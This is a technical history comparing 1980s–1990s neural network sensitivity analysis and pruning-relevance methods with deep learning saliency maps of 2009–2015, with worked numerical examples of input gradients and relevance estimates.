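# How deep learning interpretability repeated neural network analysis methods of the 1980s and 1990s

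## Two periods of research on trained neural networks

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function that turns one list of numbers, such as the colour values in a photograph, into another, such as a score for each kind of object the photograph might show. Programmers choose the function's general form, and a training procedure then adjusts numbers in it, called weights, until the outputs come close to the right answers on a collection of examples. The trained network may work well even if its makers cannot explain how. Trained-network analysis is the study of a network after training, with its weights fixed, to learn what it computes or which inputs it uses. Most researchers now call this interpretability.

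Research on trained neural networks has had two busy periods. Between 1986 and 1999, researchers measured how much a small change in each input changed a network's output, and searched for inputs that would produce a chosen output. They also deleted inputs, units and weights to see how much worse the network performed, and drew pictures of what its internal units responded to. Between 2009 and 2015, deep learning researchers, who train networks with many layers, introduced methods that use much of the same mathematics, and they seldom cited the earlier work. How much the later work repeated the earlier work depends partly on what the networks of each period were like and on what anyone can compute from a trained network.

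### A forward pass

A network consists of units in layers. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the layer below, adds a constant (its bias) and applies a fixed function to the total. The result is the unit's activation. Early networks often used the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), which maps any total to a number between 0 and 1. Units between the input and the output are called hidden units. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, described them as units whose states the task does not specify, so the training procedure must determine what they represent.

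In an invented example, a lender's network has two inputs, income and debt, both rescaled. It has two hidden units, A and B, and one output, which estimates the chance that an applicant will repay. All biases are zero. An applicant has income 1.0 and debt 0.5.

| Hidden unit | Weight on income | Weight on debt | Weighted sum | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | −2 | 2 × 1.0 − 2 × 0.5 = 1.0 | σ(1.0) = 0.731 |
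| B | −1 | 2 | −1 × 1.0 + 2 × 0.5 = 0.0 | σ(0.0) = 0.500 |

The output unit has a weight of 2 on A and −1 on B. Its total is 2 × 0.731 − 0.500 = 0.962, and its activation is σ(0.962) = 0.724, which completes the forward pass. A network with more layers repeats this step for each additional layer.

### The backward pass, for weights and for inputs

Suppose the applicant repaid, so the desired output d was 1. Rumelhart and colleagues measured the error as half the squared difference, E = ½(y − d)², where y is the actual output. Training reduces E using its derivative with respect to every weight. Backpropagation computes these derivatives with the chain rule of calculus, starting at the output and working back toward the input.

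At the output, ∂E/∂y = y − d = −0.276, and the slope of the logistic curve is y(1 − y) = 0.200. Their product, −0.055, is the rate at which the error changes as the output unit's total rises. Multiplying it by A's activation gives the derivative for the weight from A to the output: −0.055 × 0.731 = −0.040. This is negative, so a larger weight would reduce the error, and training raises the weight a little. For weights further down, the procedure multiplies −0.055 by the weight from A to the output (2) and by the slope of A's curve (0.197), which gives −0.022. Multiplying that by the income of 1.0 gives the derivative for the weight from income to A. Training repeats this for every weight and every example, many times.

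Backpropagation can continue past the lowest weights and compute gradients for the inputs. Training doesn't need these gradients, because the inputs are data and nobody adjusts them to reduce the error. *Deep learning*, a review by LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015), describes gradients passing down through every layer to the bottom, where the external input enters. This is possible because a neural network "computes a differentiable function of its input", as Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012) wrote on their slides for *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*.

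The input gradient is the set of derivatives of one chosen output with respect to each input value. To compute it, the analyst holds the weights fixed and starts from the output instead of the error, so the starting value is 1 instead of −0.276. In the lender's network, the route through A carries 0.200 × 2 × 0.197 = 0.0787 and the route through B carries 0.200 × −1 × 0.250 = −0.0500. The two routes add up to 0.0787 × 2 + (−0.0500) × (−1) = 0.207 for income and 0.0787 × (−2) + (−0.0500) × 2 = −0.257 for debt. For this applicant, a small increase in debt lowers the output somewhat more than an equal increase in income raises it.

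These numbers describe the network only near one input. Raising income from 1.0 to 1.1 increases the output by 0.0195, while the derivative predicts 0.0207. For an applicant with an income of 3 and no debt, the derivative for income is only 0.006, because the curves are nearly flat there. To describe the network in general, an analyst has to combine input gradients from many inputs in some way.

In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, one of the central papers of the second period, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) explained that their procedure resembles training, except that it optimizes the input image and keeps the trained weights fixed. Anyone who had written a program to train a network in 1986 therefore already had most of the code for this method, which makes it easy to believe that several people arrived at the same methods independently.

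### Small networks with named inputs, 1986 to 1999

Rumelhart and colleagues illustrated their training procedure with two networks small enough to analyze in detail. One has six inputs, each on or off, two hidden units and one output, which should come on if the row of six inputs reads the same from either end. Training took 1,425 passes through all 64 possible rows, and the researchers then worked out the network's solution from its weights. For each hidden unit, the weights on mirror-image positions are equal in size and opposite in sign, so a symmetrical row adds up to zero. Both hidden units then stay off, and the output unit, which has a positive bias, comes on. The sizes of the weights are in the ratio 1:2:4, so each of the eight possible patterns on one half of the row gives a different sum, which only its mirror image on the other half can cancel. Every other row switches on one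 of the hidden units, which suppresses the output. The explanation is complete, and with only 14 weights and 64 possible inputs, a reader can check it by hand.

Their other network stored two family trees. It had 24 inputs for people and 12 for relationships such as "aunt", and had to name the relative. After training on 100 of the 104 facts in the trees, it got the remaining four right. It had 576 connections, by a count of the layers. Each input stood for a named person or relationship, so a reader can readily understand a finding that one input matters more than another.

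*The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024), a survey of interpretability, describes the 1986 paper as arguably the first study in mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to recover the algorithm a network has learned. *A History of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Bau, 2024) also treats the symmetry network as an early case of interpreting a network after training. According to the survey, researchers in the following years limited themselves to networks they could read by hand, probed networks with carefully built datasets, pruned them until they were small enough to read, or extracted rules and decision trees from them. The survey leaves out sensitivity analysis, the 1990s practice of ranking inputs by how much small changes in them change the output. It also says that interest in interventions had not yet taken hold, which is hard to reconcile with the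 pruning papers it cites, since removing a unit to see how the error changes is an intervention.

Some networks of the period were larger. The historian Thomas Haigh, in *Between the Booms* in Communications of the ACM, recounts that Bell Labs trained networks to read handwritten digits from the mid-1980s, and that the technology went into commercial check-reading machines in 1996. Hansen and Rieger, in *Interpretability in intelligent systems*, point to networks for brain scans. Their inputs were voxels (small cubes of brain volume), so researchers had reason to display importance scores as a map, as one group did in 1995. These cases come closest to the conditions of the later period.

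### Out of favour

By the late 1990s most of machine learning had turned away from neural networks. LeCun and colleagues attribute this to a common belief that training would get stuck in poor local minima, settings of the weights that no small change improves, but add that large networks rarely have this trouble in practice. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2017), in a prologue to the reprint of their ImageNet paper, instead emphasise disappointing results. Networks with many layers should have been the most impressive, but they proved very hard to train because there was too little labelled data and computing power. Researchers moved to support vector machines, another method for classification. Geoffrey Hinton recalled in the lecture *The ups and downs of back propagation* that people thought this method had replaced backpropagation. Jitendra Malik, a computer vision researcher who had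 been a sceptic himself, remembered in Communications of the ACM a joke that having "neural networks" in the title lowered a paper's chances at NIPS, the Neural Information Processing Systems conference.

Most of these accounts come from people whom the revival proved right, and they probably understate how much neural networks were studied and used during the gap. Hinton notes in his lecture that psychologists went on using backpropagation for their models and that companies used it to detect credit card fraud. In 2003, *Best Practices for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Visual Document Analysis*, by Simard, Steinkraus and Platt, gave practical advice on networks for reading documents. Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy"* disputes the 2015 review's statement that the mainstream had largely forsaken convolutional networks (networks that apply the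 same small filters across an image) until 2012. Schmidhuber points out that such networks had already won a traffic sign contest in 2011 with better than human accuracy.

Still, a student who entered machine learning in those years had little reason to read the neural network papers of 1990. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* describes a 2008 Princeton course that left its writer with the impression that neural networks were a backwater. But a change of generations cannot fully explain the missing citations, because some senior researchers were active in both periods. Hinton co-wrote both the 1986 paper and the 2012 ImageNet paper. Yoshua Bengio worked on the Bell Labs check reader in the 1990s and co-wrote the 2009 report that opens the second period.

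### Deep image networks, 2009 to 2015

Interest in networks with many layers revived around 2006, and researchers compared them mainly by their scores. In *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (2009), Erhan, Bengio and colleagues sought good qualitative interpretations of what the upper layers represent. The audience for such work grew enormously after AlexNet, a network built by Krizhevsky and colleagues, won the 2012 ImageNet contest in recognizing objects in photographs.

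The change of scale is easiest to see in figures. The counts for the two 1986 networks leave out biases.

| Network | Input values | Weights | Training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetry network, 1986 | 6 | 14 | 64 rows |
| Family tree network, 1986 | 36 | 576 | 100 facts |
| AlexNet, 2012 | 150,528 | about 60 million | 1.2 million images |

AlexNet takes as input the red, green and blue values of each pixel in a 224 by 224 pixel image, and it has 60 million weights, too many for a person to read. Mueller and colleagues note that extracting rules from networks of this size became either intractable or pointless, which favoured fast methods such as saliency maps.

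The inputs had also changed. *Salience Maps* (Bau, 2024) contrasts variables such as age or heart rate with pixels, which mean very little on their own. An analyst can print a ranking of ten named variables as a table and average it over a thousand cases. A ranking of 150,528 colour values is useless as a table, and averaging it over many photographs mostly blurs it, because a pixel that shows a dog's ear in one photograph may show grass in the next. Analysts therefore have little choice but to display the scores as an image, one photograph at a time.

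Researchers in the earlier period also usually built a new network for each study, whereas after 2012, as Mueller and colleagues observe, many groups worked on a shared set of large trained models. These groups also had to answer critics of neural networks. Krizhevsky and colleagues recall that a leading computer vision conference had rejected a paper by LeCun and collaborators because it used neural networks and so gave no insight into how to design a vision system. One purpose of picturing what a network had learned was to answer this objection.

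### Four questions about an early method and a late one

"The same method" can mean several things, so it helps to separate four questions: whether the mathematics is the same, whether the purpose is the same, whether the later authors knew the earlier work, and whether the later work added something the earlier work could not do.

Carefully comparing the formulas for an earlier method and a later one usually shows whether they are mathematically the same. For example, the derivative of the error differs from the derivative of an output score, although the same backward pass can compute either.

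A researcher who ranks ten inputs may want to drop the useless ones and train again. Simonyan and colleagues computed the same kind of derivative for every pixel in a photograph and used it to find where the object was. Some readers think this difference in purpose makes it a new method, while others see a new application of an old one.

Whether the later work added anything depends on what it means to say that earlier researchers could not have done it. No one could have made a saliency map of AlexNet in 1993, because the network did not exist yet. But if the 1993 formula would have produced the same map from AlexNet, only the network and the display were new. The later work contributed to the method itself if the formula would have failed or taken years to run.

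What the later authors knew is the hardest thing to establish. A missing citation is not enough to show that an author didn't know a source, because authors also leave out what they take to be common knowledge. Bau remarks, for example, that the plain gradient map is "maybe too simple to be credited to any specific researcher". Hansen and Rieger describe Zachary Lipton, a later writer on interpretability, as "unaware" of a 1993 review whose list of requirements for good explanations closely resembles Lipton's own. They may well be right, but they give no evidence and presumably inferred this from the missing citation. A missing citation also doesn't show whether two formulas agree, what either author wanted them for, or whether the newer one does more.

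A citation does not rule out independent discovery either. Rumelhart and colleagues cited Yann Le Cun for a variant of backpropagation that he had found independently. Their paper does not cite Paul Werbos, who, as Malik points out, had noted the algorithm earlier.

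## Derivatives of the output with respect to the input: sensitivity analysis and gradient saliency maps

The input gradient is the easiest shared method to compare across the two periods, because researchers in both wrote out its formula in full. In the 1990s they mostly combined the derivatives from a whole dataset into one score per input variable, whereas after 2009 they mostly looked at the derivatives for one case at a time.

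### The derivative for a network with one hidden layer

In a network with one hidden layer and a single linear output unit, hidden unit j computes a_j = Σ_i w_ji x_i + b_j, where w_ji is the weight from input x_i and b_j is the bias. Its activation is g(a_j), where g is a nonlinear function such as the logistic function. The output is y = Σ_j v_j g(a_j) + c, where v_j is the weight from hidden unit j to the output and c is the output unit's bias.

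As in the lender's network, the input gradient adds up the routes from an input to the output. The route through hidden unit j contributes the product of w_ji, the slope of the curve g′(a_j) and v_j:

∂y/∂x_i = Σ_j v_j g′(a_j) w_ji

If the output unit has a nonlinear activation function, the slope of that function multiplies the whole sum. Each extra hidden layer adds more paths from input to output, and backpropagation computes their combined contribution.

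The weights are fixed after training, so only the slopes g′(a_j) in the formula vary from case to case. Because g is a curve, each case has its own set of derivatives. If g were a straight line, one set would describe every case, like the coefficients of a linear regression.

Take an invented network that predicts a farm's yield from its rainfall r and its fertiliser f, both rescaled so that 0 is the average:

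y = 2g(2r + 2) − 2g(2r − 2) + 2g(f)

The function g is the logistic function. Together, the first two hidden units make the yield rise with rainfall up to the average and fall beyond it. The third makes the yield rise with fertiliser. On a dry farm with r = −1 and f = 0, the totals of the three units are 0, −4 and 0, and the slopes of g at those totals are 0.250, 0.0177 and 0.250. The derivative for rainfall is 2 × 0.250 × 2 − 2 × 0.0177 × 2 = 0.929, and the derivative for fertiliser is 2 × 0.250 × 1 = 0.500. The same calculation for two more farms gives the rest of this table.

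| Farm | Rainfall | Fertiliser | Derivative for rainfall | Derivative for fertiliser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | −1 | 0 | 0.929 | 0.500 |
| Average | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.393 |
| Wet | 1 | 1 | −0.929 | 0.393 |

### One score per input

To say which input matters more to this network in general, an analyst has to reduce the three rows to one. A plain average gives 0 for rainfall and 0.429 for fertiliser, which makes rainfall look irrelevant, because its effects on the dry farm and the wet farm cancel. Researchers in the 1990s used three measures that avoid this cancellation. The mean absolute derivative is 0.619 for rainfall and 0.429 for fertiliser, the root mean square is 0.759 and 0.432, and the largest absolute value is 0.929 and 0.500.

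Ruck (1990) described an early score of this kind, called a saliency measure, in *Characterization of Multilayer Perceptrons and Their Application to Multisensor Automatic Target Detection*. The work was done at the US Air Force Institute of Technology and aimed to detect military targets in infrared and laser range images. For every training case, Ruck moved each input in turn through evenly spaced values across its range, holding the others fixed, and computed the derivatives at each point. The saliency of an input was the sum of its absolute derivatives over all the points and all the outputs. Covering the whole input space was infeasible. For one of Ruck's datasets, which had 22 inputs, trying every combination of ten values per input would require 10^22 points, whereas moving one input at a time requires only 220 per training case.

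Ruck found that the measure ranked inputs much like a conventional statistical feature-selection method did, and that useless inputs had almost no influence on the trained network. The measure also gave the inputs the same weighting whether Ruck trained the network by backpropagation or with the extended Kalman filter, which suggests that the ranking reflected the data more than accidents of training. One weakness is that some of the artificial points combine values that never occur together, and the network was not trained to give sensible outputs for them.

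Others used derivatives to understand the system being modelled, not to remove parts of the network. In the early 1990s, Guo and Uhrig used a neural network to model the heat rate of a nuclear power plant, a measure of its efficiency. They ranked the input variables by the absolute derivative of the output with respect to each one, averaged over the training data. They hoped the plant's staff could use the ranking to decide which variables deserved attention.

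*Feature Saliency Measures* (Steppe and Bauer, 1997) surveyed these scores and contrasted those that use derivatives of the output, or of the probability of error, with those that use only the size of the weights leaving each input. Weight sizes take less computation, but they leave out two of the factors in the formula above, v_j and g′(a_j). In the crop network, the squared weights add up to 8 for rainfall and 1 for fertiliser, but rainfall's average absolute derivative is less than 1.5 times fertiliser's. An input can also have large weights into a hidden unit that doesn't affect the output.

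### A procedure for deleting inputs

*Neural Networks Modeling for Yield Enhancement in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Zurada, 1994) reproduces a conference paper by Zurada, Aleksander Malinowski and Ian Cloete that sets out a complete procedure. The project used networks to predict electrical measurements on gallium arsenide wafers from measurements taken earlier in manufacture, and the team wanted software to find irrelevant inputs so they could delete them.

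The paper gives the input gradient as a product of matrices, which in the notation above is S = O′VY′W. V and W hold the output and hidden weights, and O′ and Y′ hold the slopes of the output and hidden units. For one training case, S contains the derivative of every output with respect to every input. The three researchers pointed out that S is different for each training case, even though the weights stay the same.

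They then offered three ways to combine the matrices: the root mean square, the mean absolute value and the maximum. For simplicity, they used only the root mean square in the rest of the procedure, and they noted that it fits with training, which also minimizes a squared error. The maximum keeps an input that matters in only a few cases from looking unimportant. Suppose that 98 of 100 farms had average rainfall, one was dry and one was wet. The mean absolute derivative for rainfall would then fall to 0.019, far below the one for fertiliser, but the maximum would still be 0.929. Zurada and the co-authors noted that, with the maximum, a few noisy cases can also make a useless input look important.

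A derivative depends on units, so a length in millimetres gets a smaller derivative than the same length in metres. To make the scores comparable, the analyst multiplies each one by the range of the input and divides it by the range of the output. The analyst then takes each input's highest score over all the outputs, sorts the inputs by that score and finds the largest gap between neighbours. If that gap exceeds every other gap by a set factor (the suggested value is two), the analyst deletes every input below it and trains a smaller network.

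They tested the procedure on artificial data, for which they knew the right answer. In one experiment, a network with four inputs, six hidden units and two outputs learned 81 examples. One output depended on inputs 1 and 2, the other on inputs 2 and 3, and input 4 was irrelevant. From the scores, they identified input 4 as irrelevant. A network without it reached the same accuracy in fewer training cycles. A network that lacked one of the relevant inputs could not learn the task, and its error stayed near 0.25 instead of falling to 0.001.

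The other, harder experiment had 20 inputs, ten hidden units, four outputs and 500 noisy examples. Seven inputs influenced the outputs, two of them very weakly by design. Those two ranked below some inputs that had no influence. All three ways of combining derivatives ranked the inputs in the same order, but only the two averages left a clear gap between the inputs to keep and those to remove. The researchers considered the two weak inputs dispensable at that level of error, which is reasonable if the aim is a smaller network. The misranking is more serious if the aim is to learn which inputs influence the outputs, because the low scores do not separate weak influences from absent ones.

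### Explaining one prediction

Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009), in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, wanted to know which inputs had led a model to its answer on one case. They defined the explanation of a case x₀ as the gradient at x₀ of p(x), the model's probability that a case x belongs to the positive class. This gradient, which they called an explanation vector, has one entry per input. The sign of each entry shows whether a small increase in that input would raise or lower the probability. For the crop network, the equivalent is one row of the table of derivatives.

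Baehrens and colleagues meant the method to work for any classifier, including those that output only a label and so have nothing to differentiate. For these, they built a smooth approximation. They used the classifier to label a set of points and placed a bell-shaped bump on each one. At any location, the estimated probability of a class is the share of the total bump height that comes from points with that label. They chose the bump width that made the approximation agree with the original classifier as often as possible, then differentiated the approximation. Two classifiers that give identical labels therefore get identical explanations, however differently they work inside.

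Their smallest example shows why explaining individual cases is useful. They trained a classifier to separate one species of iris, versicolor, from two others, setosa and virginica, using four measurements of each flower. The explanation vectors showed that setosa flowers differ from versicolor in having smaller petals, and virginica flowers in having larger ones. Both species belong to the class "not versicolor", but for opposite reasons, just as rainfall has opposite effects on the dry farm and the wet farm. A score based on absolute values would show that petal size matters, but not that its effect differs in direction between the two species.

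They also applied the method to a support vector machine trained to tell handwritten twos from eights in images of 16 by 16 pixels. They displayed each explanation vector as an image of the same size, with positive entries in white and negative ones in black. For several twos, this image showed the strokes that would turn the digit into an eight. When they moved digits in small steps along their vectors, some became the other digit. The explanation images were less distinct for new digits than for training digits. They showed gradients for single inputs four years before the better-known saliency maps, although the gradients were those of a model that imitated the classifier.

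The largest test concerned 6,512 chemical compounds, some of which cause mutations in DNA. Each compound was represented by counts of 142 molecular substructures. The researchers trained a Gaussian process classifier, which outputs probabilities and has an exact gradient, on 2,000 compounds and computed explanation vectors for the other 4,512. Chemists already knew ten substructures that promote mutations and five that counteract them. Nine of the ten had mostly positive derivatives, and the exception was rare in the data. In a ranking of all 142 substructures by average derivative, nine of the harmful ones were near the top, and the five protective ones had an average rank of 138.

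That ranking is ordinary sensitivity analysis with signed derivatives. Only the steroid result needed explanations of individual predictions. Epoxides, one of the ten harmful substructures, had derivatives just below zero in almost all the steroids that contain them, but positive derivatives in almost all the other compounds that do. Toxicologists had reported in 1983 that epoxides do not make steroids mutagenic. The model had learned this exception without anyone pointing it out, and an average over all compounds would have hidden it. This is probably the paper's strongest evidence that derivatives for individual compounds reveal something a dataset-wide score misses.

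### Whether anyone had done this in the 1990s

Baehrens and colleagues wrote that the neural network literature had taken "solely an ensemble view", meaning that it had scored inputs over a whole dataset and never for a single case. This is fair, given the purposes of most of that work. Researchers who want to delete an input have to delete it for every case, so explaining one case is of little use to them.

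Some early sensitivity analyses computed derivatives for individual examples, not only for the dataset as a whole. Zurada and colleagues calculated a matrix of derivatives for each training case, which contains an explanation of that case. They then combined the matrices because they were looking for inputs to delete. In the early 1990s, Klimasauskas changed each input slightly up and down around every example, estimated the derivative from the difference in the output, and plotted the results example by example. On a simple problem, the derivatives were well above zero only near the border between two classes, which showed where in the data an input mattered.

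Baehrens and colleagues describe earlier work that explained single cases by other means. In a 1992 thesis on Bayesian belief networks, which represent the probabilities of linked events, Suermondt measured how much the conclusion about a case would change if one observation were missing. In 2007 Lemaire and Féraud explained individual outputs of neural networks by varying one input at a time over an interval. Both the question and the formula therefore predate 2009. Baehrens and colleagues seem to have been the first to treat the gradient for one case as the finished result and to offer a way to obtain it from almost any classifier.

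They also acknowledged its limits. At a point where the probability is at its highest, the gradient is zero, so the method gives no explanation where the model is most confident. Similarly, the farm with average rainfall has a zero derivative for rainfall, although either drought or flood would reduce the yield. They suggested using second derivatives, which identify rainfall as the input that matters but give no direction, since both directions lower the yield. If the probability is completely flat around the case, second derivatives don't help either.

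### Saliency maps for photographs

Simonyan and colleagues applied the input gradient to a network much like AlexNet, which they had trained to sort photographs into 1,000 classes. They began with a linear model, in which the score for a class is S(I) = w·I + b. Here I is the image written as a long list of numbers, and w holds one weight per number. In such a model, they reasoned, the size of each weight indicates how important that pixel is for the class. A deep network isn't linear, but close to a particular image I₀ a linear function approximates it. This is the first-order Taylor expansion:

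S(I) ≈ S(I₀) + w·(I − I₀), where w = ∂S/∂I at I₀

The weights of the approximation are the input gradient. Pixels with large derivatives need to change the least to affect the score the most, and the researchers expected these pixels to lie on the object.

Gradient saliency maps, like the derivative scores of the 1990s, measure a input's importance by the output's sensitivity to it, which differs from the input's contribution to the present output. Even in a linear model, a pixel's weight measures how much the score would change if the pixel changed, while the pixel's contribution to the present score is its weight multiplied by its value. A pixel with the value 0 therefore contributes nothing, however large its weight.

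A colour image has three derivatives per pixel, one each for red, green and blue. The map keeps the largest absolute value, so a pixel with derivatives of 0.02, −0.05 and 0.01 gets a saliency of 0.05. For an image of AlexNet's size, this reduces 150,528 derivatives to 50,176 numbers, which can be displayed as a grey image. Taking the absolute value discards the sign, so a viewer cannot tell whether brightening a pixel would raise or lower the score. Simonyan and colleagues computed maps for ten cropped and mirrored versions of each photograph and averaged them. Each map needs one backward pass through the network, whereas estimating the same derivatives by changing one colour value at a time would take more than 150,000 forward passes.

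They differentiated the class score itself, before the final step that converts the scores of all classes into probabilities. This is a real difference from the explanation vectors of 2009. The derivative of the probability P of a class c is

∂P_c/∂x = P_c (∂S_c/∂x − Σ_k P_k ∂S_k/∂x)

where k runs over all the classes. If a pixel raises the scores of all the classes equally, the bracket is zero and the pixel has no effect on the probability, but it can still be bright on a map of the class score. On the other hand, when the network is almost certain of its answer, the derivative of the probability is close to zero for every pixel, and the derivative of the score need not be.

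### The localization test

To test whether the maps find objects, Simonyan and colleagues entered the localization part of the 2013 ImageNet contest, in which a program has to name the object in a photograph and draw a box around it. A saliency map often highlights only the most distinctive part of an object, such as a dog's face, so they used colour to find the rest. They took the 5% of pixels with the highest saliency as samples of the object's colours and the 30% with the lowest as samples of the background's. A standard segmentation program then divided the photograph into object and background according to these colours, and they drew the box around the largest connected piece of the object. They repeated this for each of the network's five most likely classes.

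The entry had an error of 46.4%, counting a photograph as correct if any of the five guesses was right. The winner had an error of 29.9%, but it was trained on hand-drawn boxes around objects, while this network was trained only on class names. The group's 2012 entry, which used older methods and was trained on boxes, had an error of 50.0%.

It is hard to tell how much the saliency maps contributed to this result. A guess counts only if both the class and the box are correct, and in a separate test the network's five guesses left out the right class for 17.7% of the photographs. If it classified the contest photographs about as well, wrong boxes account for very roughly 29 percentage points of the 46.4% error rate. The segmentation program also helped produce the boxes, and a better classifier may explain the improvement on 2012. The researchers did not report how well a trivial rule, such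 as drawing a box in the middle of every photograph, would have done. The test does show that the derivatives carry some information about where objects are, since the only other possible source in the procedure is the photograph's colours. It doesn't show that the network relied on the highlighted pixels in the way a viewer might suppose.

### Same derivative, different use

The 1994 formula would have produced the 2013 saliency map if an analyst had extended the matrix product to more layers, applied it to one photograph, kept the row for one class, left out the slope of the output unit, taken absolute values and arranged them as an image. Leaving out the slope would not change the pattern for a single case and a single output, because the slope multiplies every input's derivative by the same number. The slope does affect an average over a dataset, because the logistic curve is steepest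 in the middle, so cases with outputs near 0.5 count for more than those with outputs near 0 or 1.

Some scores from the 1990s would have been impractical for deep networks. Ruck's sampling, at ten values per input, would require about 1.5 million points for one photograph. The gradient was practical in its simplest form, computed only at the actual image.

A ranking of variables helps people make decisions about the model or the data, such as whether to drop a measurement or look more closely at one part of a power plant. The later saliency maps were also meant to give a viewer a reason to trust or distrust one answer. The two can differ. For example, epoxides rank high for compounds in general but have almost no effect in steroids.

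Simonyan and colleagues note the most recent precedent, a similar technique used by Baehrens and colleagues, but neither group cites Ruck or Zurada. The word "saliency" is not evidence of a connection to that earlier work, because vision researchers had long used it for maps of where a viewer is likely to look.

### After 2000

Researchers never stopped using sensitivity analysis. Ecologists, for example, ranked habitat variables by the partial derivatives of networks that predicted the abundance of a species. In 2005 engineers used first derivatives to select features for a network that classified handwritten digits, and compared them with those a genetic algorithm selected, a search method modelled on evolution.

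Work on saliency for choosing inputs was still appearing the year before the explanation vectors. Romero and Sopena (2008), in *Performing Feature Selection with Multilayer Perceptrons*, studied a procedure that removes inputs one at a time, starting with the least salient. They found that it chose significantly better inputs if the analyst retrained the network without each candidate in turn before deciding which to remove, and remarked that hardly anyone did this because it took so much computation. Their result also applies to derivative scores, because a derivative measures how the current network uses an input. If two inputs carry the same information, the network may depend heavily on one and still do just as well without it after retraining.

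Researchers kept using sensitivity analysis to rank a network's inputs after saliency maps appeared. Five years later, in *Determining significance of input neurons for probabilistic neural network by sensitivity analysis*, Kowalski and Kusy (2018) did so because a network may have many inputs and some matter more than others. Researchers in applied fields and in deep learning therefore worked on closely related scores at the same time for a decade or more.

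By 2024 the two names had become synonyms, at least in teaching. Bau uses "sensitivity analysis" and "salience mapping" interchangeably, but begins the history after AlexNet. In this account the plain gradient is mainly a starting point for later methods. Integrated gradients, from 2017, is probably the most widely used of these. It starts from a neutral baseline input, such as a black image, and moves in a straight line to the actual input. It averages the output's derivative with respect to each input feature along this line, then multiplies the average by the change in that feature. The resulting scores add up to the difference between the outputs at the actual input and the baseline.

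This partly solves the problem of the farm with average rainfall. If the baseline is a severe drought (r = −2) with the same amount of fertiliser, the predicted yield rises by 1.29 from the baseline to the farm. Integrated gradients assigns all of that rise to rainfall, although the derivative at the farm is zero. But the result now depends on the baseline. If the analyst chooses average rainfall as the baseline, which seems just as natural, the score for rainfall is zero again.

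## Removing units and weights: relevance scores from pruning

A researcher can measure the relevance of a unit or weight by removing it from the network, instead of differentiating the network's output. The relevance is the resulting increase in the network's error, or an estimate of that increase. Researchers developed such scores mainly for pruning, which means removing the parts a network can do without. A smaller network needs less memory and computation. It also often does better on new examples, because it has fewer weights with which to fit chance patterns in the training data.

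### The error with and without a unit

In *Skeletonization*, Mozer and Smolensky (1989) wanted to understand networks as well as improve them. They complained that inside a network, as inside a brain, "all you can see is a big pile of goo". They distrusted the size of a hidden unit's outgoing weights as a clue to its importance, partly for the reasons that make weight sizes unreliable for ranking inputs. They also noted that the effects of large weights may cancel out, and that a bias could replace a unit whose activation hardly varies.

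They therefore defined relevance directly:

ρ_i = E(without unit i) − E(with unit i)

Here E is the error on the training set. Measuring this for every unit means running the whole training set through the network once per unit, which took a lot of computing time in 1989.

To get a cheaper estimate, Mozer and Smolensky imagined a gate on each unit, a coefficient α_i that multiplies the unit's activation on its way to the next layer. The activation of a unit j in that layer becomes o_j = f(Σ_i w_ji α_i o_i). With α_i = 1 the unit works normally, and with α_i = 0 it has no influence. The derivative of the error with respect to α_i, taken at full strength, gives the rate at which the error changes as the gate begins to close. If the error went on changing at that rate until the gate was shut, the relevance would be

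ρ̂_i = −∂E/∂α_i at α_i = 1

One backward pass per training example gives this estimate for all units at once. The gates always stay at 1 and are used only to derive the formula. The derivative fluctuated a lot during training, so the two researchers smoothed it by adding 0.2 times each new value to 0.8 times the running estimate.

### The vanishing derivative

The estimate can fail badly in a well-trained network. In an invented example, one hidden unit with an activation of 1 feeds a logistic output unit, and the desired output is 1. Without the hidden unit, the output is 0.5. The table compares the hidden unit's actual relevance with the gate estimate for a small and a large weight between the two units. The squared error is ½(y − d)², as before, and the linear error is |y − d|.

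| Weight | Output | Relevance, squared error | Estimate, squared error | Relevance, linear error | Estimate, linear error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.089 | 0.053 | 0.231 | 0.197 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.125 | 0.0002 | 0.493 | 0.033 |

The unit matters more with the larger weight, but the squared-error estimate of its relevance falls almost to zero. This happens because the derivative of the squared error contains the factor y − d, which vanishes as the output y approaches its target d. Mozer and Smolensky therefore trained their networks on the squared error but used a separate backward pass to compute relevance from the linear error, whose derivative with respect to the output has size 1 however close the output is to the target.

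A related problem arises even if the remaining error is large. Closing a unit's gate shrinks all its outgoing weights in the same proportion, so ∂E/∂α_i = Σ_j w_ji ∂E/∂w_ji. Training stops improving the network when every ∂E/∂w_ji is zero, and a gate estimate computed from the same error is then zero for every unit. The linear error avoids this because training minimizes a different function.

It only partly fixes the problem, because the estimate still contains the slope of the output unit's curve, which also shrinks as the output nears 0 or 1. In the table's second row, the linear estimate is about a fifteenth of the actual relevance.

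The choice of error function can reverse the ranking of units by relevance. Mozer and Smolensky trained a network with four on/off inputs, A to D, to switch its output on if A and B were both on, or if all four inputs were off. One hidden unit learned the rule about A and B, and the other learned the all-off exception. Over 100 training runs, the linear error gave the rule unit an average relevance of 1.49 and the exception unit 0.17. The squared error gave them 0.029 and 0.033, which ranks the exception unit first. They explained that the network always learns the exception last, so the error on the exception is still the largest when training stops and dominates the squared-error estimate.

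### Experiments with skeleton networks

Another of their tests had four inputs whose correlations with the desired output were 1.0, 0.6, 0.2 and 0. The network needed only the first, but its weights followed the correlations, at 3.15, 1.23, 0.83 and −0.01, so someone judging by the weights would have thought that three inputs mattered. The actual relevance was 5.36 for the first input and close to zero for the rest. The estimated relevance was 0.46 for the first and within 0.03 of zero for the others. This identified the right input, but the estimate was less than a tenth of the actual relevance, probably because of the flat output curve.

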